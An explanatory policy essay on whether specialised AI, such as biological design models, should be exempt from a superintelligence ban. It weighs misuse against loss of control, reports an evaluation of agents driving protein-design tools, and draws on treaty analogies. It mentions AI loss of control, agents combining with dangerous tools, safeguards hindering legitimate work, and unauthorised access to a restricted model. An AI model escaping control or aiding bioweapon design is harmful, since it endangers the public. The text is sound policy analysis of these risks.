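Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, is a different danger from loss of control, in which a system acts in ways that its operators did not intend and can't stop. Anthony Aguirre and other supporters of a ban on superintelligence tie loss of control mainly to systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable. Evo 2 has no plans and takes no actions, so its escape is not a concern. But a person could misuse it, and its narrowness does not protect against that.

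Each way of writing an exemption deals with these dangers differently.

| Who or what is exempt | Does the limit prevent loss of control? | Does it prevent misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a narrow range of tasks | Largely, unless an agent uses them as tools | No, because dangerous biological models qualify |
| Systems with a stated medical use | Not if a general model can carry a medical label | No, because users can ignore the label |
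| Models with little training compute | Partly, because the most capable general models usually need a lot | No, because a dangerous biological model can be small |
| Systems whose important steps a person directs | Yes, if the person really decides | No, because the person may be the one who intends harm |
| Military and intelligence agencies | No | Only by keeping the systems from outsiders |

An exemption for narrow systems is therefore defensible in a law meant to prevent loss of control over AI, if another law covers misuse. The American bill to ban superintelligence covers both risks, so it could ban a biological AI model because of a danger that has little to do with superintelligence.

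### When an agent uses specialised tools

The two dangers are harder to treat separately when a general agent runs the specialised model. The agent can plan and act, and the biological model gives it a skill it lacks. Stanford's Virtual Lab used this combination to design antibody fragments against COVID-19, and a harmful project could use the same arrangement.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well general models handle biological tools in a sensitive protein-design task carried out entirely on computers. The task consisted of a plan and eight practical steps, and each of 15 models had ten attempts at every part. Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused everything. Only one model got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps.

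Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole job. The successful model had a perfect record on four steps and rates of 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the others:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

That is about one complete success in 37 attempts. The estimate assumes that the steps are independent, and the models received correct material at the start of each step, so they might do worse unaided. But by the end of 2026 these models were already well behind the best available. The two strongest models tested scored higher than 11 human specialists at planning the work and choosing among the results, while the specialists did as well or better at running the design software.

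In this test, only a model's own refusal stopped it, because the specialised tools ran for anyone who called them. A law could exempt the tools and rely on the agents to refuse, but it would then need every capable agent to have safeguards, including those that anyone can download. The four downloadable models did worse than the two leading models on most steps, which gives regulators some time. A drawback of relying on refusals is that safeguards often get in the way of legitimate work, according to scientists who spoke to Teran.

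Laboratories are a further limit. Teran describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, but adds that such laboratories can usually automate only particular procedures. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that companies have begun to connect design software directly to automated laboratories, mostly in dry runs so far. If this becomes routine, DNA orders may no longer pass through a person who could notice something odd.

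### Would specialised services stay separate?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not take the form of one general agent. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of work. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that produces a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might translate documents and another might design proteins, and people could combine them as needed.

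Such a collection could be as capable as a general agent. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his term plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Agents would still exist as products for particular purposes, but they would not be the centre of the system.

This is the most developed case for thinking that specialised parts could give society the benefits of superintelligence. It is also a problem for an exemption granted one product at a time. If every service qualified as narrow, the law would permit the whole collection, however powerful it became. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler's later restatement, includes AI research among the possible services, so a ban on self-improving AI would have to cover at least one service that looks specialised.

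In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that people would keep using AI only as a tool. The essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, whose example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

Gwern's reply begins with an economic argument. If a person's checks take up half the time in a process, making the rest instant only doubles the speed, so the owner gains more from removing the person as the AI improves. People who stay may lose the skill to notice mistakes and end up approving whatever the AI produces.

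The second part, about intelligence, is that an agent should learn more efficiently than a system that only answers questions, because it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. Gwern adds that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action.

Events have supported the economic argument. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are general models that work as agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to customer demand. Drexler expected many separate services to provide a broad range of capabilities, but developers have mostly built that range into single models.

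These products still keep Drexler's division of labour, though. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, Teran reports, and purpose-built models still beat broader ones at some biological tasks. AlphaFold remains a tool, which agents now use. This fits Gwern's claim that an agent can do whatever a tool can, but only if the agent has access to the tool, and a law could control that access.

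The pressure to remove people probably also varies by field. A clinical trial takes years, so a drug company saves little time by cutting a scientist's afternoon review of a molecule. A security team may have minutes to stop an intruder, and could lose the network while waiting for a human check. A condition requiring people to make the important decisions is therefore likely to last longer in drug discovery than in cyber defence.

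### Lessons from chemical and nuclear treaties

Governments have regulated dual-use technology before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or research, and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for cleaning water but not for poisoning people. The treaty's lists of chemicals mainly determine how closely inspectors monitor them, so a newly invented poison is covered even if it isn't listed.

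The quantity test matters because anyone can claim a good purpose. A laboratory that tests antidotes might need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not justify having a tonne.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station (usually to less than 5%) or for a bomb (to about 90%), so inspectors measure and account for the material. But a country can develop much of the technology legally and then leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

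Some features of these treaties suit software much better than others.

| Feature | Would it work for specialised AI? |
|---|---|
| A test of purpose | Yes, if inspectors can compare the stated purpose with other evidence |
| Limits on quantity | Not for copies of a model, but possibly for chips, sensitive data and synthetic DNA |
| Lists with different levels of scrutiny | Yes, but retraining can move a model into a higher class |
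| Inspection of declared sites | Yes for models on a company's servers, no for models people have downloaded |
| Accounting for missing material | No, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place |
| Peaceful use in return for inspection | Yes |

The chemical treaty's most useful idea is that an item must fit its stated purpose. For software, a regulator could ask whether a model's purpose requires its training data, abilities and connections. A tumour-detection device does not need training on viral genomes or an account with a DNA supplier. A vaccine-design model may legitimately need both, so its maker should expect closer inspection.

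### Conditions for an exemption

Most specialised models could be exempted without conditions. The two triggers that Hanke and colleagues propose, an expected dangerous ability or sensitive training data, would identify the few that need conditions. An exemption for those models would have to address four things.

The exemption should apply to a particular version of a model and end if somebody trains it on sensitive data. Limiting all retraining would do too much damage, because about one in five of the biological models in Epoch AI's database started from an existing model. Even the narrower limit is enforceable only if the developer keeps the weights private. The riskiest models would therefore have to stay on controlled servers, which would make it harder for other scientists to check or extend the work.

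Regulators should assess an agent and its tools as one system. The company that hosts a risky tool could log the agent's requests, require a person to approve any DNA order, and make a named organisation responsible for every automated account. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, separates tools that help design or engineer biology from those that only classify or check it. Only the design and engineering tools would need these rules.

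NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* outlines a framework in which a tool's risk level determines who may use it and how the developer checks that users are legitimate. Such controls can fail. Teran cites reports that people got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission within days of its announcement, even though Anthropic had restricted it to vetted partners. Universities, which build most biological models, would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for secure servers and vetting, so governments would probably have to provide them.

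The law should require screening of every DNA order, because some people will get hold of a dangerous model whatever the other rules are. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a plan from the research organisation RAND that similarly combines protecting sensitive tools and data with disrupting access to the materials for a weapon.

The conditions on retraining, agents or access would do little about a model that anyone can already download, such as Evo 2, and could apply only to its successors. Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to ask how far a proposed model would go beyond those already available, and a regulator would need to ask the same before deciding how strict to be.
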